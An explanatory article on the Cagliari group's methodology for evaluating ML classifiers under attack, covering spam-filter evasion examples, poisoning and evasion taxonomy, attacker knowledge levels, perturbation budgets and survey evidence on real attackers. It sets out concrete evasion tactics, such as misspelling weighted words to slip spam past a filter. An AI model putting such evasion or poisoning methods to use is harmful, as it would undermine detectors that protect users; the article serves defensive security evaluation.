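# Evaluating the security of machine-learning classifiers under attack: the methodology of Biggio, Roli and colleagues

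## Why ordinary test accuracy does not measure security

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and fingerprint readers all contain one, and most learn their rules from labelled examples. In each case, someone gains when the classifier makes a mistake and can often change the data it works on. Security evaluation measures how far a classifier's performance falls when someone deliberately manipulates its data. A pattern-recognition group at the University of Cagliari in Italy developed a general procedure for it. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) gives the full statement of this procedure, first published in a journal in April 2014.

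### How a spam filter reaches a decision

Much of the early research used spam filters as its example, and a simple one fits on a single line. The filter first turns an email into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In the "bag of words" version each number stands for one word of a fixed vocabulary and equals 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. Word order drops out. A linear filter then computes a score, the discriminant function:

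g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

The x's are the features, the w's are weights that the learning algorithm sets from the training emails, and w₀ is a constant. Words more common in spam get positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter labels the email legitimate if g(x) is below a decision threshold, here zero, and spam otherwise.

Suppose a spam filter uses four words with invented weights: +3 for "viagra", +2 for "cheap", −1.5 for "meeting" and −2 for "seminar", with a bias of w₀ = −1. An email containing "viagra" and "cheap" scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "seminar", the score falls to 0.5, and the filter still blocks the email. Respelling "cheap" as "che4p" changes that feature from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by another 2 to −1.5. The email now gets through, and its sales pitch is as readable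 as before.

A filter's false positive rate is the fraction of legitimate email that it labels spam, and its false negative rate is the fraction of spam that it labels legitimate. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate email. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the fraction of spam caught, or true positive rate, against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, which is 1 for a filter that separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 for random guessing.

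Losing a legitimate email usually costs the user far more than seeing a spam, so most of the curve is of no practical interest. Biggio and colleagues therefore keep only the part with false positive rates from 0 to 10%:

AUC₁₀% = ∫₀^0.1 TP(FP) dFP

TP and FP are the true and false positive rates. The best possible value is 0.1, and random guessing gets 0.005.

### The assumption behind cross-validation

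Designers estimate a classifier's future performance by testing it on examples that it did not train on. In k-fold cross-validation, they split the collected data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, repeat until every part has served as the test set, and average the results. Bootstrapping instead draws the sets at random, with replacement. Both methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data the classifier meets in operation follow the same distribution as the data already collected. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) note that learning itself depends on this assumption, because only then can low error on the training set be taken as a sign of low error later. They add that an attacker with some control over the training or operational data can easily violate this assumption.

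In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured how a spam filter performs when a spammer changes messages to evade it. They took 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and ran ten-fold cross-validation on a naive Bayes filter, which sets each word's weight from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of about 97%. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter now missed all 481 spam messages. Its accuracy was still 83% because most of the mail was legitimate, but this is very slightly worse than having no filter, since the filter still blocked the 2 legitimate messages.

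Test accuracy can rank the less secure of two classifiers higher. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam, so an ordinary comparison would favour it. But a spammer who could first send test messages to the filter needed to add 9 words to get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

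A few very strong weights made the maximum entropy filter more accurate, but also made it easier to evade for a spammer who could send test messages. The researchers scaled the weights so that words with a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked spam past the filter. The most helpful single word then had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. For a spammer who could not send test messages and had to guess good words from public text collections, naive Bayes was the easier target, requiring 112 words compared with 149 for maximum entropy. A claim that one filter is more secure than another therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker can do.

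### Attack and ordinary drift

Data also change when nobody is attacking. The topics of legitimate email shift over the years, for instance, so a filter trained on old mail slowly loses accuracy. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift and have methods for handling it. Dalvi and colleagues explain that these methods do not solve the problem of spammers, because they allow the source of the data to change over time but not in a way that depends on the classifier. Spam does change in this way, since spammers choose words based on the weights the filter has given them.

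To simulate drift, they trained the filter on the linguistics list and tested it on a separate collection of conference and job announcements mixed with spam. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on that second collection. The change of subject matter did far less harm than 20 chosen words did. Two data sets are limited evidence, though, and other kinds of drift may do more harm.

An evaluation under drift tests whether the classifier recovers quickly after a change, as Biggio and colleagues note, whereas a security evaluation is used to find the attacks that the designer should counter before deployment.

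### A vocabulary for attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes.

Influence describes which stage the attacker targets. A causative attack alters the training data, which changes what the classifier learns, while an exploratory attack acts on the trained classifier without affecting its training.

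The security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes. In an integrity violation, the classifier labels harmful inputs as harmless. In an availability violation, the classifier makes so many errors that its legitimate users can no longer rely on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information about its training data or its users.

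An attack's specificity ranges from targeted, where the attacker cares about one input or a few, to indiscriminate, where any error of the right kind is enough. A spammer who wants to deliver one particular message is at the targeted end, while one willing to send whichever of fifty messages gets through is near the indiscriminate end.

The later paper by Barreno and colleagues illustrated the main combinations with attacks on a spam filter:

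| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The attacker sends harmless mail containing the words of a planned spam. A filter that retrains on it later lets the spam through. | The attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. A filter that retrains on it starts to block normal mail. |
| Exploratory | The attacker respells telltale words, or swaps them for synonyms, until the spam passes. | The attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign. Bounce messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |

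Barreno and colleagues illustrate the causative integrity case with two messages. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" contains the same words as the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", so a filter that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. The exploratory availability case differs in that the filter need not make any error, because the bounces are legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this type against learning components, and suspected that someone who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training data has easier ways to do it.

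Most current work uses the terms evasion and poisoning instead. An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. A poisoning attack changes or adds training data so that the classifier trained on it misbehaves. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, treats these as the more common names for exploratory and causative attacks. However, the Berkeley group's exploratory class is wider than evasion, because it also includes probing a classifier only to learn about it.

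The taxonomy classifies attacks but does not measure them. The Cagliari procedure uses it to build an attacker model, which is a set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. An evaluator can derive a concrete attack from these assumptions.

### Where the field began

The Cagliari group had been publishing on attacks against classifiers since 2008. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested whether combining many linear spam filters would even out the word weights and so make the combined filter harder to evade. They used a method for evaluating performance under attack that they said they were still developing. The 2014 framework paper put such a method into general form.

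The subject became famous in the same year, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks for recognising objects would misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. Many later papers date the study of adversarial attacks from that result, which Biggio and Roli call the primary misconception about the field. They trace its first work to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and point to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2007 and a special journal issue in 2010. They also stress that security researchers began by asking how someone might get past a detector, whereas Szegedy and colleagues set out to understand what deep networks had learned. Szegedy and colleagues had expected that they would have to alter an image visibly before its label changed.

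Biggio and Roli are arguing partly that their own work came first, but the record supports them on the date. The spam experiments of 2004 and 2005 already included a simulated attacker, a limit on the changes and a count of the resulting errors. The new finding in 2014 was how small a change could fool the best image classifiers of the day.

### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

The history of image spam shows what happens when designers wait for each attack before responding. Around 2005 or 2006 (accounts differ), spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text-only filters could not read it. Filter designers responded by extracting the text with optical character recognition and by checking for signatures of known spam images. Spammers defeated both methods by adding random noise to the images, and researchers then developed classifiers that used visual features.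 The volume of image spam later fell, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, consider the cause debatable. They note that the countermeasures may have helped, but that the images also took spammers more time to generate and more bandwidth to send.

This is a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the defence and finds a way round it, and the designer studies the new attack and updates the classifier, usually by retraining it or adding features. Reacting works up to a point. When Lowd and Meek retrained their two filters on messages with added words, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. That result depends on the filter retraining faster than spammers can find new words. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of the contest, and it did not settle. The spammer dropped words that had lost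 their value through overuse, those words became useful again, and the filter's performance swung between two levels.

In a proactive arms race, the designer identifies likely threats before deployment, simulates them, adds countermeasures where the damage warrants it, and repeats the process on the new design. This cannot cover attackers whose aims or methods nobody has foreseen. Biggio and colleagues claim only that it delays each step of the reactive race, because a real attacker needs more time and skill to find a remaining weakness. In *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) recommend using the proactive and reactive approaches together.

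One could try to predict the attack by treating the classifier and the attacker as players in a game and solving for the equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues took this approach and found the general solution infeasible to compute, because it requires the probability of every possible input and the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Biggio and Roli raise the more basic concern that real attackers may not pursue the objectives assigned to them in the game.

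The framework paper uses what-if analysis, a common practice in security engineering. The evaluator fixes a set of assumptions, works out the best attack they allow, and measures the damage, without predicting which attacks will occur. The result holds only under those assumptions. For example, it might be the share of spam that a filter catches if a spammer knows the filter's weights and can change up to 20 words per message. The value of the result depends on how realistic the assumptions are and on whether the simulated attack is the best one they allow.

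For each attack scenario of interest, the evaluator takes four steps:

1. Define the scenario. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and derive the attack strategy from them.
2. Model the data under attack. Specify whether the attack affects training data, test data or both, what share of each class it touches, and how it changes the features.
3. Build the training and test sets. Start from ordinary splits of the collected data and put simulated attack samples where the model calls for them.
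4. Train and test the classifier on these sets with the usual performance measure. Repeat with stronger attacks to see how fast performance falls.

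## Stating the attacker's goal and knowledge

An evaluator needs a way to get from general assumptions about an attacker to one particular attack. Biggio and colleagues do this by assuming that the attacker is rational, meaning that it picks whichever manipulation best serves a stated goal, given what it knows about the classifier and which data it can change.

### Writing a goal as a formula

A goal such as "get spam past the filter" is too vague to simulate, because it doesn't specify whether one delivered message is enough, or whether barely evading the filter counts as much as evading it by a wide margin. Biggio and colleagues therefore express the goal as an objective function, a formula that gives each possible manipulation a higher number the better it serves the attacker. They derive it from the security violation and the specificity of the attack. For an indiscriminate integrity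 violation, it can be the fraction of malicious samples that the classifier labels legitimate. In a targeted privacy violation, the attacker may want to recover one enrolled user's fingerprint from the system's answers to test inputs, while sending as few inputs as possible.

Biggio and Roli write the general problem as:

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

Here D_c is the set of samples the attacker starts from, D_c′ is a manipulated version of it, and Φ(D_c) contains every version the attacker can produce. A is the objective function and θ is the attacker's knowledge. A depends on θ because attackers can judge a manipulation only by what they know or believe about the classifier. If those beliefs are wrong, the attacker optimizes the wrong function, and the evaluator measures how well the attack still works on the real classifier.

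For the four-word spam filter with score g(x), a spammer with one message can use the objective A(x′) = −g(x′), which increases as the filter scores the message as more legitimate. The original message scored 4, so A = −4, and the version that got through at −1.5 has A = 1.5. A spammer who has fifty messages and cares only about how many are delivered would instead use the number of messages that score below zero. That spammer gains nothing by lowering a message's score from −0.1 to −1.5, and would do better to modify another message that still scores just above zero.

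Classifiers with more than two classes require one more decision. By 2018, Biggio and Roli separated attack specificity, meaning which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, from error specificity, meaning which wrong class those inputs should receive. In an error-generic attack any wrong class will do. In an error-specific attack the input must end up in a class that the attacker has chosen. If f_i(x) is the classifier's score for class i, k is the true class and t is the chosen one, the objective functions are:

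error-generic: A(x′) = max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′), minus f_k(x′)

error-specific: A(x′) = f_t(x′), minus max over l ≠ t of f_l(x′)

Each objective becomes positive when the attack succeeds. Biggio and Roli illustrate error-specific attacks with the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, trained to recognize 28 objects. In one case, the system classified a slightly altered picture of a laundry detergent as a cup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unaltered picture scores 2.0 for detergent, 1.5 for hair spray and 0.3 for cup. An error-generic attacker starts at 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, while an attacker who wants the label "cup" starts further from success, at 0.3 − 2.0 = −1.7. Every successful error-specific attack also succeeds as an error-generic one, so an evaluator who reports only error-specific results makes the classifier look stronger than it is against an attacker who will accept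 any error.

The distinction between error-generic and error-specific attacks doesn't matter for a spam filter, because spam can be misclassified in only one way. Some authors call error-specific attacks "targeted", but Biggio and Roli use that word only for attacks on particular inputs, as in the Berkeley taxonomy.

### What the attacker knows

Biggio and colleagues list five items, and the evaluator decides for each whether the attacker has it:

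1. the training data;
2. the feature set;
3. the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function, for example a linear one;
4. the trained parameters, such as the weight of each word;
5. feedback, such as the labels the classifier gives to inputs that the attacker submits.

In their later survey, Biggio and Roli write the first four components of the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features, f the algorithm and w the parameters. A hat over a letter marks a component that the attacker has to estimate or replace. Feedback has no letter, but the attacker can use it to improve the estimates, for example by having the classifier label data they have collected.

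Drebin, an Android malware detector, can illustrate all four levels of knowledge that the survey names. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues rebuilt it for their experiments in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). The detector describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to edit the contacts list. It then classifies the app with a linear support vector machine (SVM), an algorithm that learns one weight per feature.

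| Level | θ | What an attacker of Drebin has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f, w) | The labelled apps it learned from, the full feature list, the algorithm and every weight |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The feature list and the algorithm. The attacker gathers and labels other apps and trains their own linear SVM on them |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The feature list. The attacker trains some other classifier, perhaps a neural network, on the apps they have gathered |
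| Zero knowledge | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | The fact that it judges Android apps, guesses about what it examines, and possibly its verdicts on submitted apps |

In both limited-knowledge cases, the attacker develops the attack on a surrogate classifier and hopes that it also works on the real one. The surrogate-learner case also includes attackers who know the real classifier's algorithm but find it too hard to optimize against directly.

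Knowing the data, features and algorithm does not give the attacker the exact parameters. In one image experiment, Suciu and colleagues gave the attacker everything needed to retrain the victim's network. 78% of the attacks worked on the attacker's copy, but only 70% worked on the victim's network, because the training software processed the images in a different order each time.

Biggio and Roli explain that "zero knowledge" is a misleading name for attacks that papers claim can succeed without any substantial knowledge of the features, algorithm or data. The same is true of the more common name, "black box". An attacker always knows what the classifier is for. Someone attacking a network that tells animals apart, for example, knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its input features are pixels. Attackers also need some idea of which changes the classifier can detect. If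 a malware detector observes programs while they run, adding code that never executes has no effect on its verdict, and the attacker learns nothing from trying. The notation for the zero-knowledge level therefore puts a hat on every letter to mark partial knowledge, and an evaluator who uses this level should state what the attacker guesses about the data and features.

### Why perfect knowledge comes first

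A perfect-knowledge test assumes the worst case. Biggio and Roli describe its result as an empirical upper bound on the loss of performance, since an attacker who knows less should not do more damage. This result is also the easiest to interpret. When a limited-knowledge attack fails, the classifier may have resisted it or the surrogate may have been a poor copy, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the failure alone.

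Security engineers also have an older reason to assume little secrecy. Security by obscurity relies on hiding a system's details from the attacker, whereas security by design means building a system that stays secure even if the attacker learns them. Biggio and colleagues follow security by design and advise evaluators to assume as little secrecy as is realistic. Almost nothing about Drebin is secret, since Suciu and colleagues could rebuild it with the original algorithm and training set.

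The bound holds only if the simulated attack is the best one available. In another of their image experiments, attackers who could alter only 75% of each picture succeeded 78% of the time, while attackers who could alter all of it succeeded 70% of the time. The second group could have made the same changes as the first, but their method did not find the better attack.

### Are four levels enough?

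Suciu and colleagues consider the usual levels of attacker knowledge too coarse. They found one paper whose black-box attacker knew the complete feature representation and another whose black-box attacker had only the raw data. They also point out that security companies tend to hide features more than algorithms. For example, a commercial malware detector may have a publicly known architecture but combine ordinary features with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score for each file.

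None of the four named levels fits an attacker of that detector. Both limited-knowledge levels assume that the attacker knows the full feature list, and the zero-knowledge level assumes that the attacker knows neither the full list nor the algorithm. But the notation is more flexible than the names, because an evaluator can describe this attacker as (D̂, X̂, f, ŵ). The criticism therefore applies more to the customary labels than to the idea of listing what the attacker knows.

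Their own scheme, FAIL, rates the attacker separately on Features, Algorithms, Instances (the training examples available to the attacker) and Leverage (the features the attacker can modify). The Cagliari group counts Leverage as capability. Each dimension comes with questions for the designer. Which features could stay secret, and could the attacker obtain their exact values? Is the class of algorithm known? Does the attacker have enough examples to train a good classifier? Which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects?

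To see how much each gap matters, Suciu and colleagues ran an evasion attack on a network that reads handwritten digits, with 100 attempts per setting, and 1,717 poisoning attacks on Drebin, each meant to get one particular malicious app accepted. The success rates on the victim's classifier were:

| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% |
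| Some of the features | 3–7% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or network design | 10–20% | 33–35% |
| Some of the training data | 18% | 27% |

Hiding features from the attacker weakened the attack most in both cases, and the attacker could not easily detect this. With 62% of each digit image hidden, 86% of the evasion attempts worked on the attacker's own classifier, but only 7% worked on the victim's.

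These figures do not show that hiding features is a reliable defence. When the researchers poisoned a classifier of colour photographs, hiding 66% of the features left the attack's success rate at 71%, about the same as with full knowledge. The digit results also come from a single attack method. An earlier study of that method reported over 80% success for attackers with limited knowledge. Suciu and colleagues attributed the difference to how those attackers expanded their training data, which gave them a closer copy of the victim. A low success rate under limited knowledge therefore partly reflects the quality of the surrogate the evaluator chose to build.

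In its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as the Cagliari group does, and also by the type of machine learning and the stage of the system's life cycle. NIST issued the taxonomy in March 2025, and the OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026), a catalogue of AI policies, still listed that edition in May 2026. It covers generative as well as predictive AI, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*. The taxonomy is meant to provide a shared vocabulary, so an evaluator can use its headings but still has to specify θ and A for the system at hand.

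### Evidence on real attackers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic objection that attackers with anything like perfect knowledge may hardly exist. A classifier's gradient shows how a small change in each feature affects the score, and an attacker who knows the parameters can use it to find the most damaging changes. The team, which includes staff of Meta and two security companies, searched a database of over 1,600 reported AI failures and found two results for the keyword "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

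They then looked for such attacks in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate the websites of known companies to steal passwords. The detector compares logos and page layouts using several image classifiers and passes doubtful cases to human analysts. In July 2022, it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain for the 40 most imitated websites. Two of the authors went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The rest merely looked unlike anything in the training data.

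The tricks in those 100 pages took little effort. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped images and 16 left the name out; some used several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have used gradient computations to make the pages, but said that they could not be certain. Near the end of their 2023 talk, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

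This evidence also has a gap, because the analysts received only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-informed attacker would aim for pages that the detector misclassifies with high confidence, and those would never have reached the analysts.

An evasion contest held in 2021 shows more clearly what people can do with feedback alone. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would pass them. They could not inspect the detectors but received a phishing probability for every page they submitted. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to build surrogates, but this would have required too many queries, so they relied on their expertise in web pages instead. This took two people 42 days, while the single contestant who used 608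 queries finished by day 12. Query counts may therefore leave out most of the effort an attack takes.

Real systems often give attackers less feedback than the contest did. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as four layers, which check in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. A spammer has to get past all four. Spammers who fail usually cannot tell which layer stopped them, and they may get different responses to the same post.

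Surveys of practitioners support the same conclusion. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), including Biggio, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 17.3% said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the learning component itself. Three of the five reported evasion, and two of those three, who worked with autonomous vehicles, doubted that it was deliberate. In the clearest poisoning case, which involved no computation, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them. When asked why evasion might not matter to them, participants most often said that outsiders had no access to the necessary data.

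In a larger survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners directly what third parties could access. Only 4.1% let outsiders both see the model and submit inputs, the conditions for an evasion attack with full knowledge of the parameters. The share that let outsiders submit inputs, whether or not they could also see the model, was 34.6%. Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of cases.

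The practitioners tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number. In 36.5% of cases outsiders could send none, in about 16% they could send fewer than 100, and in another 16% they could send as many as they liked. In 4.8% the limit was between 100 and 1,000, although eight of the eleven black-box evasion papers in the comparison needed that many. An attack that takes 500 queries also works where there is no limit, so the mismatch between the papers and practice is smaller than these figures suggest.

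Both surveys rely on volunteers' own reports. The 2023 figures count only the access that companies grant, and an attacker may learn more than that. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) built their systems by further training a model obtained from a third party. If that original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a good surrogate from the start.

More recent papers have repeated the objection or worked around it without adding observations of attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical in network intrusion detection because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for its claim that real cases are absent. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient-based attack and assumes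 that a real attacker would follow a similar strategy, but would try random changes and keep the best one at each step instead of using gradients. This assumption is plausible, though nobody has observed such attackers. If it holds, gradients mainly save the attacker computing time.

### How far the worst-case reply goes

Defenders of perfect-knowledge testing reply that it shows what would happen if a classifier's secrets came out. Past incidents cannot show this, because attackers have little reason to try harder while simple tricks such as blurring a logo still work. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future. If a classifier withstands the best possible attack by someone who knows everything about it, the designer need not worry about how much real attackers know.

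The reply is much less helpful when a classifier fails the test. Failure shows that a damaging attack exists, but not whether anyone would carry it out, and a designer with a limited budget has to choose between threats. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that adversarial examples were not his main concern for this reason. He asked "why prioritize this one?" when plenty of more common attacks already got past detection.

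Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier does not cover the worst case for the system around it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on an object recognizer that exploited the system's processing of the image before classification. The classifier correctly labelled the image it received, but the processing had already changed that image. An evaluator who defines the goal as "make the classifier wrong" would miss this attack, however much the simulated attacker knows. The goal should describe what the attacker wants from the whole system, such as a phishing page that stays online.

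For these reasons, evaluators need to supplement a perfect-knowledge test with at least one that assumes only the knowledge outsiders can realistically get. In their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still worth having, because such attackers are more common. Testing against a weaker attacker can also change which classifier looks better, as it did for Lowd and Meek's two spam filters. An evaluator who simulated only spammers able to send test messages would have recommended naive Bayes even to a mail service where spammers can't send them.

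## Setting the attacker's capability and perturbation budget

An attacker who knows every weight of a classifier can do no harm without some way to change its data. Capability, the third part of the attacker model, states what the attacker can change and by how much. Biggio and colleagues ask the evaluator to settle four items:

1. whether the attacker influences the training data, the test data or both;
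2. whether the attack changes the proportions of the classes, and how far;
3. how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones;
4. which features the attacker can change, and how far, given the constraints of the application.

In Biggio, Roli and colleagues' spam example, the spammer can alter only test messages and does not change the proportion of spam. The spammer controls every spam message and no legitimate ones, and can insert or misspell any words, up to n_max per message.

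Class proportions need a separate item because they affect accuracy even when the classifier's error rate on each class stays the same. Suppose a filter catches 90% of spam and passes 99% of legitimate mail. Its accuracy is 94.5% when half of the mail is spam. If spammers send so much that spam makes up 90% of the mail, accuracy drops to 90.9%, even though they have not disguised any messages.

The constraints in the last item come from the task. Attackers often can't change one feature alone, since adding a word to an email, for example, also makes the email longer. Malware must also still work after attackers modify it.

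Biggio and Roli later put all of this into Φ(D_c), the feasible set in their general formula. The set can have any shape, but an algorithm can search it more easily if the evaluator describes it by inequalities. For an evasion attack that turns x into x′, Biggio and Roli use two:

d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The first inequality limits the total size of the change, and d_max is the perturbation budget, which most recent papers write as ε. The second is a box constraint, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each feature separately. (In a poisoning attack, the budget is usually the share of the training data that the attacker controls.)

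### Measuring the size of a change

For yes-or-no features, the usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two vectors differ. The spam email that got past the four-word filter had two added words and one respelled word, so its Hamming distance from the original was 3.

For numerical features, evaluators measure the change vector δ = x′ − x with one of four norms:

- ℓ0 is the number of entries that are not zero.
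- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute values, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry.

For δ = (3, 0, −4, 0), ℓ0 is 2, ℓ1 is 3 + 4 = 7, ℓ2 is √(9 + 16) = 5 and ℓ∞ is 4. ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling the change does not double it. With yes-or-no features, every altered entry counts as 1, so ℓ0, ℓ1 and the Hamming distance are equal. The ℓ∞ norm is then 1 for any nonzero change, so it is useless as a limit.

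The choice of norm affects what an attack on an image looks like. According to Biggio and Roli, attacks under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit normally alter all pixels slightly, which resembles blurring, while attacks under an ℓ1 limit alter a few pixels strongly, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise.

Box constraints keep pixel values between 0 and 255. They can also keep part of an input unchanged, because a feature can't change if its lower and upper bounds both equal its original value. An evaluator can fix the background of a photograph this way and let the attacker alter only the object, as someone might with a printed sticker.

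Setting only a feature's lower bound to its original value lets the attacker increase the feature but not decrease it. This constraint suits malware detectors that examine a program's code without running it, because a malware author can easily add instructions that never execute, but removing instructions may break the program.

The restriction on how the attacker may change an email can matter more than the budget. With a budget of two words, a spammer who may misspell words can get the original four-word email past the filter by misspelling "viagra" and "cheap", which lowers its score from 4 to −1. A spammer who may only add words can lower the score only to 0.5, which still counts as spam. A larger budget would not help this spammer, because "meeting" and "seminar" are the only words with negative weights.

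### Where the budget comes from

The best way to set a budget is to work from the application and ask what the attacker would lose by making a larger change. A spammer who changes a message too much, for example, may leave customers unable to read the sales pitch. This rarely gives one exact number, so Biggio and colleagues repeat the spam evaluation with increasing values of n_max. Organizers of tests often settle for round numbers. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with budgets of 0, 25, 50 and 100 changed features, out of as many as 1,461,078. The detector that caught the most malware at 100 changes won. Results under such a budget support claims about attackers who face that limit, and the strength of those claims depends on the evidence that attackers do face it.

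An evaluator can also base the budget on human perception if the attacker needs a change that people won't notice, but should then check that changes within the budget do go unnoticed. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) checked this for changes of up to 8/255 in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). It used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, on which identical images score 0. The attacked images scored 0.067 on average. For comparison, saving an image again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. Close inspection revealed the change in a minority of the images, so the paper calls the perturbation small but does not claim it is invisible.

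Most research on image classifiers uses perturbation budgets set by convention. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A shared budget lets researchers compare classifiers tested by different teams, but it is no evidence that a real attacker would stop at 8, and the comparison may come out differently at another ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) avoids choosing a single ε by measuring robustness over the whole range of budgets, under all four norms, but it does not settle whether any of those norms describes the attacker's real limits.

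### What a total budget leaves open

Even when the norm and ε are fixed, very different attacks can share a budget. These three changes all have an ℓ1 norm of 7:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1.96 |
| (2, −2, 2, −1) | 4 | 7 | 3.6 | 2 | 3.8 |

The last column is the squared ℓ1 norm divided by the squared ℓ2 norm, and it rises as the change spreads over more features. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used this measure to study whether ℓ1 attacks on images depend on large changes to a few values. They kept the total budget B and added a cap c on each value:

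‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

On CIFAR-10 the budget was B = 4, which is enough to change four colour values from zero to the maximum. If each value can change by at most 16/255, an attacker has to change at least 64 values to use the whole budget.

The team tested three attack algorithms on six combinations of an ordinarily trained classifier and a data set. In each of the 18 settings, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under a cap of 32/255 or lower. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the median setting kept 97% of its success, the largest single change shrank by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled. For example, one attack on a classifier of ImageNet photographs succeeded 89% of the time without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255.

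Results were mixed for classifiers trained on attacked images. For those trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one of the two algorithms lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. A designer therefore can't assume that one cap suits all classifiers.

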